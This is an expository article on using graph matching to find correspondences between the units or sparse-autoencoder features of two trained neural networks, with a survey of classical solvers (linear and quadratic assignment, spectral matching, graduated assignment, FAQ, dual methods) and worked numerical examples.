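# Graph matching between the internal features of two neural networks

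## Features, units and what a correspondence between two networks means

Graph matching is the task of pairing the nodes of two graphs so that nodes joined by an edge in one are paired with nodes joined by an edge in the other. Researchers in computer vision use it to find the same points in two photographs of an object. It also applies to neural networks, which consist of parts joined by connections of known strength. Two networks that learned the same task from the same data can behave almost identically while their parts are in different places, so someone who has worked out what the parts of one network do still doesn't know where to find their counterparts in the other. A correspondence specifies which parts of one network match which parts of the other.

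A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, which are single neurons or, in many image networks, channels that each apply one detector at every position of the image. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. For a whole layer, $z_{\ell+1} = \sigma(W_\ell z_\ell + b_\ell)$, where $z_\ell$ holds the activations of layer $\ell$, $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ hold the weights and biases, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed, and adjusts them step by step.

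To compare two networks, researchers usually run the same inputs through both and record the units' activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) represents a layer's activations as a matrix $R$ with one row per input and one column per unit.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that represents one property of the input, such as "is written in French". A direction is a fixed set of proportions across the layer's units, and the feature is strong when the activations extend far in that direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features this way and uses small networks to study superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, and one unit contributes to several features.

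*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how superposition can work. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. If $h$ is 1, the first feature is on; if it is −1, the second is. A decoder that applies ReLU to $h$ and to $-h$ recovers both features correctly unless both are on, in which case they cancel and the decoder outputs 0 for both. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, the decoder still accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance. The best purely linear decoder accounts for half, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs.

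A unit can respond to several unrelated features without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that when two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the units' axes, both units respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. Researchers also dispute how common superposition is in large networks. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its best-known examples, and estimates that in one language model roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a unit's range, taken separately) have one main role. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise found that most units in a related model have a single or dominant role. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a unit contributes two unrelated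 concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. All of this evidence concerns units within one network at a time. Matching depends on how each network divides roles among its units, and two networks can do this differently even if every unit in both has a single role.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to undo the mixing. It rewrites the activation vector $x$ of a layer as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, its dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as an encoder followed by a decoder:

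$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder produces $z$, which is usually a much longer list of numbers than $x$ and mostly zeros. Each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each column by its feature's strength and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes entries of $z$ towards zero. Gao and colleagues favour the TopK variant, whose encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. They trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

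SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from few pieces, which isn't quite the same as finding the features the network uses. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. An SAE's dictionary is an estimate, and training a second SAE with another seed can give a partly different one.

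### Why two training runs order their units differently

An example network has two inputs, a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of three ReLU units, and one output, the weighted sum of the three activations. The table gives its weights and each unit's activation on the input (1, 3).

| Unit | Weight on first input | Weight on second input | Bias | Activation on (1, 3) | Outgoing weight |
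|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 3 |

Units A, B and C have activations 1, 3 and 2 and outgoing weights 2, −1 and 3, so the output is 2·1 − 1·3 + 3·2 = 5. If the units are reordered as C, A, B and each keeps its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight, the output is 3·2 + 2·1 − 1·3 = 5. The two versions agree on every input because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If the units move but the outgoing weights stay in place, the output becomes 2·2 − 1·1 + 3·3 = 12, so the incoming and outgoing weights must move together. Three units have six possible orders, so six sets of weights give the same function.

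Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write the general rule for reordering a layer's units as $W'_\ell = PW_\ell$, $b'_\ell = Pb_\ell$ and $W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}P^\top$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix, a matrix of zeros and ones that reorders a list. They count about $10^{3498}$ orderings for a network with three layers of 512 units. The seed alone determines which ordering a training run ends up with, so unit 17 in one run has no particular relation to unit 17 in another.

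Units can be rescaled as well as reordered without changing a network's function. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function the same, so the raw size of an activation means little across runs. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow still more changes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the units of a transformer's feed-forward layers can be in any order. It also shows that the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, can be rotated as a whole if the weights around it compensate, and reordering cannot undo that rotation.

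These symmetries relate different sets of weights that compute the same function. Two independently trained networks differ by more than that, since they learn slightly different functions and may also mix their features differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how much such mixing can lower the correlation between paired units. If a unit in one network carries a single feature and the closest unit in the other carries an equal mix of three, their correlation is at most $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58, even though both networks contain the feature in full. They also trained pairs of toy networks on 64 features from different seeds, and compared how the units of each pair combined the features that both networks represented. Almost every unit's best match had a correlation below 0.5. Replacing units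 with SAE features raised the match sharply for networks of 16 and 32 units but lowered it for networks of 8 units, perhaps because those pairs had few features in common.

### What a correspondence is good for

Explaining the parts of a large network takes a lot of work, and developers replace their networks often. A correspondence lets them use an explanation of a feature in the old network as a first guess about its partner in the new one. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a working example of a shared index. The researchers translated activations from four language models into a common space and trained a single SAE there, so that feature 19604, which responds to cardinal numbers, has the same number in every model. On matched inputs, any two models shared roughly 24 of their 32 strongest features, and the overlap was just as high for a model that was not used to train the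 SAE. This index is shared by construction, whereas graph matching looks for one between networks that were not built to share it.

The same goes for probes, simple classifiers that read one property from a network's activations, and for circuits, which the AI company Anthropic (2025) describes as the processes by which features interact. A circuit is hard to carry over because its features must have partners in the other network, and those partners must affect one another in the same way. The correspondence therefore has to match edges as well as nodes.

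A correspondence would also help to show what a new model has gained or lost. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each unit of a fine-tuned model with the same unit in the original to find the units behind behaviours that fine-tuning had added, such as backdoors. They needed no matching, because fine-tuning starts from the original's weights and each unit keeps its index. Networks trained from different seeds have to be matched first, and a unit left without a partner could be new, or the method could have failed to find its match.

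### The forms a correspondence can take

A one-to-one correspondence gives every unit exactly one partner and can be written as a permutation matrix. Linear assignment methods score each pair separately, while quadratic assignment methods also score how well the relations between units in one network match those between their partners in the other.

A partial correspondence leaves some nodes unmatched. *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) describes work on "Rosetta neurons", units in different vision models whose activations rise and fall together over many inputs. The remaining units need not match anything. Many SAE features can also lack a match, even between dictionaries trained on the same network. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same embedding model and found that between 26% and 59% of the feature directions had a match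 in every larger dictionary.

A one-to-many correspondence divides a node's weight among several partners. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) analyse the case where one dictionary has a single feature and the other splits it into parts that are never active together. If two parts have 64% and 36% of the original's energy (its mean squared activation), their similarities to the original are the square roots of those shares, 0.8 and 0.6. One-to-one matching would keep the pair with similarity 0.8 and leave the other part unmatched or match it to a wrong partner.

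The loosest form of correspondence is a linear map between the two networks' activation spaces, which predicts each unit of one network as a weighted sum of all the units of the other. Such a map doesn't pair individual units, but it can still translate directions between the networks. If $h_A \approx M h_B$, then a probe with direction $v$ in network A becomes a probe with direction $M^\top v$ in network B. However, Klabunde and colleagues report the objection that, when a layer has more units than there are recorded inputs, an invertible linear map can turn any full-rank set of activations into any other, which makes a perfect fit uninformative. Restricting the map to rotations and reflections makes it much less flexible.

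Many comparisons of networks produce only an overall similarity score, which does not show which units correspond. One common family of methods computes how similar each pair of inputs looks inside each network, then compares the two tables of similarities. With inner products the table is $RR^\top$, where $R$ has a row for each input and a column for each unit. Reordering the units with a permutation matrix $P$ leaves the table unchanged, since $(RP)(RP)^\top = RR^\top$, so the table does not record which unit is which. Other scores average over an explicit pairing, but an average of 0.8 could come from every pair agreeing fairly well or from four fifths agreeing perfectly and the rest not at all. For this reason Suvorikova and colleagues break their total down into the contribution of each feature.

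### Checking a match

The cleanest test of a matching method uses a correspondence that the experimenter already knows. The experimenter shuffles the units of a trained network by the rule above, perhaps adds some noise to the weights, and counts how many units the method matches correctly between the original and the shuffled copy. A method that does badly here is unlikely to do better on harder cases. Success is weaker evidence, because every unit in a shuffled copy has a correct match, while two independently trained networks may have no correct matching.

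For real pairs of networks, researchers can match features on one set of inputs and measure how well the partners agree on another, as Longon and colleagues did with five-fold cross-validation. This guards against pairs that agree by luck, but it cannot establish that partners do the same job. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two SAE features can be active on exactly the same inputs and point in unrelated directions, or point in the same direction and never be active together. They also compare features' effects on the network's output. If that output depends linearly on the activations, the similarity of two features' effects is their activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the output changes that their directions produce. Activation similarity is therefore an upper limit on the similarity of effects, which can be low even when the activations agree closely.

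Matched units, unlike matched SAE features, also let one merge the networks by averaging their aligned weights, then measure the merged network's loss, the error that training reduces. On the input (1, 3), the three-unit network and its shuffled copy both output 5. Averaging their weights position by position gives a network that outputs 7.25, but restoring the order before averaging gives 5 again. Ainsworth and colleagues measure the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights minus the mean loss at its ends. They reduced it to zero for two independently trained image networks of the ResNet type, and Theus and colleagues reached low or zero barriers for transformers by allowing rotations as well as reorderings. A low barrier is good evidence for the alignment as a whole, but a few wrong pairs among unimportant units would hardly change it.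 A high barrier is harder to interpret, because the matching may be poor or no good matching may exist. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed networks that no permutation can merge.

Swapping matched parts comes closest to testing whether they have the same function. Yao and Feucht mention experiments that stitch the first layers of one model to the later layers of another, where good performance suggests that the representations at the seam are compatible. Single pairs can be tested in a similar way, by replacing one unit's activation with a suitably rescaled copy of its partner's. If the output hardly changes, the two units are interchangeable on those inputs. However, replacing a unit that has little influence will hardly change the output whichever partner is used, so the experiment needs randomly chosen partners for comparison. Stitching has a similar weakness when it includes a trained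 layer between the two models, because that layer can learn to compensate for a mismatch. Shi and colleagues also stress that a substitute can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation.

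## How graph matching finds correspondences between images

A program that matches two photographs of the same object usually starts by choosing distinctive spots in each, called keypoints, such as the corner of a window. It summarises the appearance around each keypoint in a list of numbers called a descriptor. The keypoints of each photograph become the nodes of a graph, and the edges record the distances or angles between them. A good matching pairs keypoints that look alike and whose edges have similar values.

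### Linear assignment

The simplest approach ignores the edges. If $U_{is}$ is the similarity in appearance between keypoint $i$ in the first image and keypoint $s$ in the second, linear assignment finds

$$\max_{M}\ \sum_{i,s} M_{is}\,U_{is}$$

where $M_{is}$ is 1 if $i$ and $s$ form a pair and 0 otherwise, and every row and column of $M$ contains a single 1. Taking the most similar pair first can give a poor total. Suppose keypoint 1 has similarity 0.9 to keypoint $a$ and 0.8 to $b$, while keypoint 2 has 0.8 to $a$ and 0.1 to $b$. Starting with 1–$a$ leaves 2–$b$ and a total of 1.0, whereas 1–$b$ and 2–$a$ give 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm always finds the best total. Its cost is $O(n^3)$ for $n$ keypoints, as Shen, Niu and Zhu (2023), in *Lightning graph matching*, note, so twice as many keypoints take about eight times as long.

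Appearance alone often isn't enough to find the right correspondences. If a facade has twenty identical windows, their descriptors are the same and every way of pairing them scores equally well. In *Feature Correspondence via Graph Matching*, Torresani, Kolmogorov and Rother (2008) matched video frames of a jumping child, with over a hundred keypoints per frame. Linear assignment had an error of 48%, and adding spatial terms to the score reduced it to 21%.

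### Quadratic assignment

Suppose keypoints A, B and C in the first image have distances AB = 3, BC = 4 and AC = 5. In the second image, keypoints X, Y and Z have distances XY = 4.1, YZ = 5.2 and XZ = 2.9. All six keypoints look the same, so we can use only the distances to match them. We score a pairing by taking the difference between each distance in the first image and the distance between the two partners in the second, then adding up the squares of the three differences.

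| Partner of A | Partner of B | Partner of C | Distances to compare with 3, 4 and 5 | Squared mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | X | Y | 2.9, 4.1, 5.2 | 0.06 |
| X | Z | Y | 2.9, 5.2, 4.1 | 2.26 |
| Y | X | Z | 4.1, 2.9, 5.2 | 2.46 |
| Y | Z | X | 5.2, 2.9, 4.1 | 6.86 |
| X | Y | Z | 4.1, 5.2, 2.9 | 7.06 |
| Z | Y | X | 5.2, 4.1, 2.9 | 9.26 |

The pairing A–Z, B–X, C–Y has by far the lowest mismatch. B–X also appears in the pairing with mismatch 2.46, so how good a match it is depends on the partners of A and C. Linear assignment therefore cannot express this score.

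Haller, Feineis and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Graph Matching Algorithms in Computer Vision*, write the general problem as a cost to minimise:

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{i,j}\sum_{s,t} c_{is,jt}\,x_{is}\,x_{jt}$$

Here $x_{is}$ is 1 if keypoint $i$ is matched to keypoint $s$ and 0 otherwise, and each keypoint may belong to at most one pair. The cost of choosing the pairs $i$–$s$ and $j$–$t$ together is $c_{is,jt}$, which counts only if both $x_{is}$ and $x_{jt}$ are 1. In the triangle, choosing A–Z and B–X together has a cost of (3 − 2.9)² = 0.01. The entries $c_{is,is}$ are the costs of single pairs, usually based on differences in appearance. This general form of quadratic assignment is called the Lawler form. Many papers maximise affinities instead of minimising costs, which only changes the sign. With $n$ keypoints in each image, a full table of costs has $n^4$ entries, or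 62.5 billion for 500 keypoints.

The factorised form, or Koopmans-Beckmann form, needs only one table per image. It applies when each cost is a product of one number from each graph. Squared mismatch qualifies if every keypoint has a partner, as Vogelstein, Conroy and colleagues (2011), in *Fast Approximate Quadratic Programming for Large (Brain) Graph Matching*, show with a short calculation. For symmetric distance matrices $A$ and $B$ and a permutation matrix $P$,

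$$\|A - PBP^\top\|_F^2 = \|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(APBP^\top)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and the last term adds up the products of matched distances. The first two terms are the same for every pairing, so the smallest mismatch goes with the largest sum of products. Counting each distance once, the squares of the triangle's sides add up to 50 in the first image and 52.26 in the second, and the products for the best pairing add up to 51.1. The mismatch is therefore 50 + 52.26 − 2 · 51.1 = 0.06, as before. For 500 keypoints the two tables hold 500,000 numbers. If some keypoints stay unmatched, however, the first two terms vary with the matching and the shortcut fails.

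Trying every pairing is easy for three keypoints, but 30 keypoints allow about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ pairings. Quadratic assignment is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that solved every instance quickly could also be used to solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems quickly. Nobody has found such an algorithm. Gold and Rangarajan (1996) give a simple argument for NP-hardness in *A Graduated Assignment Algorithm for Graph Matching*. If edges are either present or absent, and each pair of matched edges earns one point, then the best matching gives the largest set of edges that the two graphs have in common, and finding that set is known to be NP-hard. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and many matching problems from real images are easy.

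### Motion, bending and hidden points

Sliding or turning an object within the picture moves its keypoints but doesn't change the distances between them, so the mismatch stays the same. The method therefore tolerates motion that preserves distances. A zoom changes all the distances, and moving the camera around a building shortens some more than others, but matching can still work when the changes are moderate. Gold and Rangarajan matched 28 hand-marked points on a coffee cup to a table scene with 84 points, in which the cup's size differed by a factor of about 1.3, and every match was correct.

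Torresani and colleagues also compare the directions of edges. Unlike distances, directions can distinguish a shape from its mirror image, but they change when the object rotates. A direction term therefore assumes that the object has roughly the same orientation in both images.

Bending changes some distances far more than others. If an upper arm is 30 cm long and the forearm 25 cm, the shoulder and wrist are 55 cm apart when the arm is straight and 39 cm apart when the elbow forms a right angle. The distances from shoulder to elbow and from elbow to wrist stay the same. Torresani and colleagues therefore penalise changes in distance only between each keypoint and its few nearest neighbours. In their tests on handwritten digits, the error was about the same with two, three or four neighbours, so two were enough. This assumes that short distances stay the same even when long ones change,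 which is reasonable for limbs and paper but less so for materials that stretch.

A soft penalty also helps with bending, because it limits how much one badly distorted edge can affect the total cost. For a standard set of house images, Haller and colleagues use the cost $-\exp(-(d_{ij}-d_{st})^2/2500)$ for matching an edge of length $d_{ij}$ to one of length $d_{st}$. The reward is 96% of its maximum when the lengths differ by 10, 37% when they differ by 50, and almost zero when they differ by 150. With a squared penalty, the difference of 150 would add 22,500 to the cost, which could outweigh many good edges. The soft penalty assumes that most edges change little and that its width, here 50, suits the distortion. It also doesn't factorise into one number from each graph, so it needs the general form.

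As an example of occlusion, suppose the first image has a fourth keypoint D, at distances 5 from A, 7.2 from B and 6 from C, which is hidden in the second image. Matching A, B and C as before and leaving D out gives a mismatch of 0.06. Any matching that pairs D and two of the others with X, Y and Z has a mismatch of at least 4.82. However, the number of hidden points isn't known in advance, and if there were no penalty for leaving points out, the matching with the lowest mismatch would be an empty one.

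The usual solution is to add dummy nodes and match leftover keypoints to them, with a fixed penalty for each. If the penalty is 1 for each unmatched keypoint in the first image, the correct matching has a total of 0.06 + 1 = 1.06, while matching only two keypoints gives at least 2.01. If the penalty is only 0.02, the correct matching totals 0.08 but a matching of two keypoints totals 0.05, so the program discards a good pair. A penalty that is too high makes the program accept false pairs. If the second image contains a stray keypoint W, and pairing it with D adds a mismatch of 3, the program will pair them rather than leave D unmatched whenever the penalty is above 3. The method relies on one fixed penalty to separate true pairs from false ones across the whole image.

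Haller and colleagues show that adding enough dummy nodes turns any incomplete matching problem into a complete one. Each keypoint gets its own dummy in the other image, so if one image has four keypoints and the other has three, both graphs end up with seven nodes. Solvers that require graphs of equal size can then handle the problem.

Torresani and colleagues add a further penalty when one keypoint has a match and its neighbour does not, since an obstacle usually hides a whole patch. They tested the effect of each part of the score on ten pairs of handwritten digits. The error was 36.3% with the full score and 40.8% without this penalty. Forcing all points to match raised the error to 48.7%, hardly better than the 49.5% of linear assignment on appearance. On these images, distances between keypoints helped very little unless the program could leave points unmatched.

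Distances alone can also fail to determine which pairing is correct. Suppose a triangle in the first image has sides PQ = PR = 5 and QR = 3. Swapping the partners of Q and R never changes the total mismatch, whatever the second image contains, because PQ and PR are the same length. The two pairings therefore tie. A difference in appearance breaks the tie, and so does a fourth keypoint that is closer to Q than to R, provided that measurement noise doesn't obscure the difference.

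### Spectral matching

Most solvers first relax the problem by replacing the yes-or-no choice for each pair with a number. They then solve this easier problem and round the result to a matching. *A Spectral Technique for Correspondence Problems using Pairwise Constraints* (Leordeanu and Hebert, 2005) does this with a new graph whose nodes are candidate pairs, such as A–Z. The edge between two candidate pairs has an affinity, which is high when the pairs agree.

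The triangle example has nine candidates. If the affinity is the exponential of minus the squared difference in distance, the affinity between A–Z and B–X is 0.99, and the affinity between A–X and B–Y is 0.30. Two candidates that share a keypoint conflict, so their affinity is 0. The solver gives every candidate a score of 1, then replaces each candidate's score with the sum of the other candidates' scores, each weighted by its affinity with that candidate. After one round, the correct candidates A–Z, B–X and C–Y have scores of 1.97, 2.58 and 2.63, and none of the other six exceeds 1.75. The solver rescales the scores and repeats the step until they settle. By then, the three correct candidates have at least 90% of the highest score, and the rest have about 40% or less. The settled scores form the principal eigenvector of the affinity matrix. Finally, the solver accepts the candidate with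 the highest score, deletes every candidate that conflicts with it, and repeats this with the candidates that remain.

Leordeanu, Sukthankar and Hebert (2011), in *Unsupervised Learning for Graph Matching*, explain why this works. Correct pairs are consistent with one another and form a tight cluster, while wrong pairs are consistent only by chance. Repeated structure undermines this reasoning, because if each window in a long row is matched to its right-hand neighbour in the other image, nearly all the wrong pairs are perfectly consistent with one another.

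Each round takes $O(n^4)$ operations with a full affinity table, and $O(n^3)$ in the factorised form. Shen and colleagues reduced the total to $O(n^2)$, because the principal eigenvector in the factorised form is a product of two shorter ones, one for each graph. These give each keypoint a single number, and the solver sorts the keypoints in each image by number and pairs them in order. In the triangle example, the order is C, A, B in the first image and Y, Z, X in the second, which gives the correct pairing. Shen and colleagues prove that the method recovers the matching between isomorphic graphs if no two nodes in the same graph have the same number. Small distortions can easily change the order of nodes whose numbers are close.

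### Graduated assignment

Gold and Rangarajan's algorithm keeps a table $M$ of match strengths between 0 and 1 that starts nearly uniform. In each round, it computes the support for every pair, $Q_{is} = \sum_{j,t} C_{is,jt} M_{jt}$, where $C_{is,jt}$ is the compatibility of two pairs. A pair gets strong support if it is compatible with pairs that already have high match strengths. The algorithm then sets each strength to $\exp(\beta Q_{is})$ and alternately divides every row and every column by its sum until all the sums are close to 1. An extra row and column serve as dummy nodes.

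When the parameter $\beta$ is low, the strengths in the table stay close together, and raising it moves them towards 0 or 1. Gold and Rangarajan raised it from 0.5 to 10 in steps of 7.5%, which gives the algorithm a chance to correct early mistakes before the strengths settle near 0 or 1.

A round takes $O(lm)$ time, where $l$ and $m$ are the numbers of edges in the two graphs. This is fast for sparse graphs but reaches $O(n^4)$ if every node has an edge to every other. In one experiment, Gold and Rangarajan generated random graphs with 100 nodes, in which any two nodes had a 16% chance of an edge. They deleted a tenth of the nodes, shuffled the rest, and matched the result to the original. Fewer than 1% of the matches were wrong.

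Rangarajan, Yuille and colleagues later proved that the algorithm converges. The gradual normalisation matters for convergence. *On the Convergence of Graph Matching* reports that a version that uses the Hungarian algorithm to pick a definite matching in every round can cycle through the same solutions without settling.

### The Fast Approximate QAP algorithm

Vogelstein and colleagues wanted to match brain graphs, whose nodes are neurons or brain regions, and designed an algorithm for the factorised form. It works with a doubly stochastic matrix, meaning a table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to 1. For symmetric matrices it runs as follows:

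1. Set every entry of $P$ to $1/n$.
2. Compute $APB$, which gives the support for each pair under the current $P$.
3. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the permutation matrix $Q$ with the most total support.
4. Replace $P$ with $(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$, using the value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that gives the best score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $P$ stops changing, then round it to a permutation with the Hungarian algorithm.

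The best $\alpha$ is easy to find because the score is a quadratic function of $\alpha$. In the triangle example, the uniform start makes the support for a pair proportional to the product of its two keypoints' total distances. These totals are 8, 7 and 9 for A, B and C, and 7.0, 9.3 and 8.1 for X, Y and Z. Step 3 matches the keypoints in order of their totals, which already gives A–Z, B–X and C–Y. Step 4 then moves all the way to that pairing, and another round changes nothing.

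The algorithm runs in $O(n^3)$ time when the number of rounds is limited. It finds only a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, so the result can depend on the starting point. On QAPLIB, a standard library of 137 quadratic assignment problems, it found better solutions than all four of its competitors in about 94% of cases. *Graph Matching via Optimal Transport* (2021) describes an extension to graphs of different sizes and to cases where the user already knows some of the pairs.

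### Dual methods and fusion moves

None of these solvers can show whether a better matching exists. Dual methods can, because they also compute a lower bound on the cost of any matching. They get this bound by splitting the problem into easier parts, solving each part separately, and adding up the minimum costs.

Suppose there are only two matchings. Matching G has a cost of 1 in one part and 3 in the other, for a total of 4. Matching H has costs of 3 and 2, for a total of 5. The minimum costs of the two parts are 1 and 2, so the lower bound is 3, which is too low to show whether G is optimal. The solver may move costs between the parts as long as each matching's total stays the same. If it changes G's costs to 2 and 2, the minimum in each part becomes 2 and the bound rises to 4. This equals G's total, so no matching can have a lower cost. If the bound never reaches the cost of the best matching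 found, the gap between them still limits how far that matching can be from the optimum.

Torresani and colleagues divided the problem into one part that handles the costs but ignores the one-to-one rule, and many small parts that they solved by exhaustive search. Their method found a provably optimal matching for all six pairs of frames of the jumping child, but its error was still 20.5%. An approximate solver that found the optimum for only one pair had an error of 20.7%. Nearly all of the remaining error therefore came from the score, and a better solver could not have removed it.

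A dual solver also needs a way to produce good matchings. *Fusion Moves for Graph Matching* (Hutschenreiter, Haller and colleagues, 2021) does this by combining existing ones. Given two matchings, each keypoint may keep its partner from either, as long as no two keypoints share a partner. If one matching is right about the left half of an image and the other about the right half, fusion can combine the correct halves. The result never has a higher objective value than either original. New matchings come from a randomised procedure that gives each keypoint in turn the unused partner that keeps the objective lowest. Hutschenreiter and colleagues found that variety among these matchings matters more than their individual quality. A more careful procedure gave matchings with lower objective values, but they were so alike that fusing them helped little.

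One round of their dual solver takes time proportional to the number of costs, which is $O(n^4)$ for a full table. Earlier dual methods from operations research, such as the Hahn-Grant solver, need $O(n^5)$.

### How the solvers compare

Haller and colleagues ran 20 open-source algorithms on 451 problems from computer vision and biological imaging. The table shows the percentage of problems in four of their datasets that each algorithm solved to optimality within one second. The two sets of house problems use the same images but define the costs differently. The third row shows a version of the Fast Approximate QAP algorithm for the general form of the problem.

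| Solver | Cost per round for dense graphs | Certifies an optimum? | House, dense costs | House, sparse costs | Cars | Motorbikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral matching | $n^4$ | No | 0 | 96 | 7 | 40 |
| Graduated assignment | $n^4$ | No | 0 | 100 | 57 | 55 |
| Fast Approximate QAP | $n^3$ if factorised | No | 100 | 0 | 7 | 20 |
| Fusion moves alone | $n^3$ | No | 100 | 100 | 77 | 90 |
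| Dual method with fusion moves | $n^4$ | Yes, if the bound is tight | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 |

The dual method with fusion moves solved about 97% of the 451 problems, and fusion moves alone solved about 95%, often faster. Haller and colleagues concluded that the solvers most often used as baselines, including spectral matching and graduated assignment, are no longer competitive.

The results in the two house columns depend heavily on the costs. Spectral matching and graduated assignment went from almost no optimal solutions to almost all of them when the costs became sparse. The Fast Approximate QAP algorithm did the reverse, leaving every keypoint unmatched with sparse costs. This is probably because the version tested takes its starting point from the costs of single pairs, which are all zero in the sparse problems.

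Large problems can also be easy to solve. In one dataset, the task is to match the 558 cell nuclei named in an atlas of a worm species to more than twice as many candidates in an individual worm. The dual method with fusion moves found the optimum in 93% of these problems within a second, but it named only 89% of the nuclei correctly. Hutschenreiter and colleagues attribute the errors to costs that don't describe the worms accurately enough. Matching one worm to another without the atlas was much harder. No solver reached a known optimum, and the best accuracy was 58%.

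These results may not hold for graphs from other fields. Haller and colleagues point out that the standard lower bounds are often exact or nearly exact for vision problems but loose for QAPLIB, where costs are usually dense and factorised. On such problems, a dual solver may find the best matching but be unable to prove that it is the best.

### Learned matchers

More recent systems train a neural network to produce the descriptors and costs, which researchers used to design by hand. *Ensemble Quadratic Assignment Network for Graph Matching* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these systems have become much more accurate on public datasets, mainly because of better descriptors, while their solvers mostly resemble the older algorithms. Training may call the solver at every step, so speed matters more. Learned matchers also tend to handle rotations and noise that were absent from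 their training data less well than classical solvers do. Tan and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both. They treat each round of a classical solver as one layer of a neural network that operates on candidate pairs, run several solvers in parallel, and let them exchange results after every round. Their system can match graphs with thousands of nodes because it works on random samples of candidates.

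## Turning a trained network into a graph

A matching solver needs two graphs with numbers on their edges, and often a score for how similar a node in one graph is to a node in the other, ignoring edges. In a photograph, keypoints and the distances between them are obvious choices. A trained network offers several kinds of nodes and edges, and the wrong choice can make two copies of the same network look different. A useful edge value stays the same when someone rewrites the network without changing its function, and varies enough between edges to tell the nodes apart.

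### Choosing the nodes

The units of a hidden layer are the most direct choice of nodes. The nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so two units can be swapped without changing what the network computes, but they generally can't be mixed. A transformer's residual stream, however, can be rotated as a whole without changing the computation, so its individual coordinates have no fixed identity, and the nodes there have to be directions, such as SAE features.

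The weights of an attention layer can change in even more ways without changing its function. The layer consists of heads, which compare vectors called queries and keys to determine which positions in the text to read from. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that any invertible linear change to a head's queries leaves the function the same if the keys change to compensate. A single query coordinate is therefore a poor node. Theus and colleagues use whole heads as nodes and compare them by products of their weight matrices, in which these changes cancel.

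The nodes can also be input examples, such as images or sentences, with edges that record the distances between the activation vectors the examples produce in one layer. Matching two of these graphs pairs the examples, so it is mainly useful when the pairing is unknown, for instance when one network has processed English documents and the other French ones. Once the examples are paired, a researcher can compare how units in the two networks respond to them.

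### Choosing the edges

The weights between units in adjacent layers form a graph that can be read from a network's parameters without running the network. Reordering the units only relabels this graph, but rescaling a ReLU unit changes its edge weights. Zhao and colleagues list similar changes for other designs. With the tanh nonlinearity, flipping the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Where batch normalisation standardises a unit's input over a group of examples, multiplying the incoming weights by any positive factor also leaves the output unchanged, without adjusting the outgoing weights. Scaling every unit to a standard size before comparing weights removes the rescaling, but not the sign flips.

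Units in different feed-forward layers of a transformer have no direct weights between them. Each unit adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap describe, and later units read the stream through their incoming weights. The inner product of the output vector and those incoming weights can serve as the edge between two units. Rotating the stream rotates both vectors in the same way, so the inner product stays the same.

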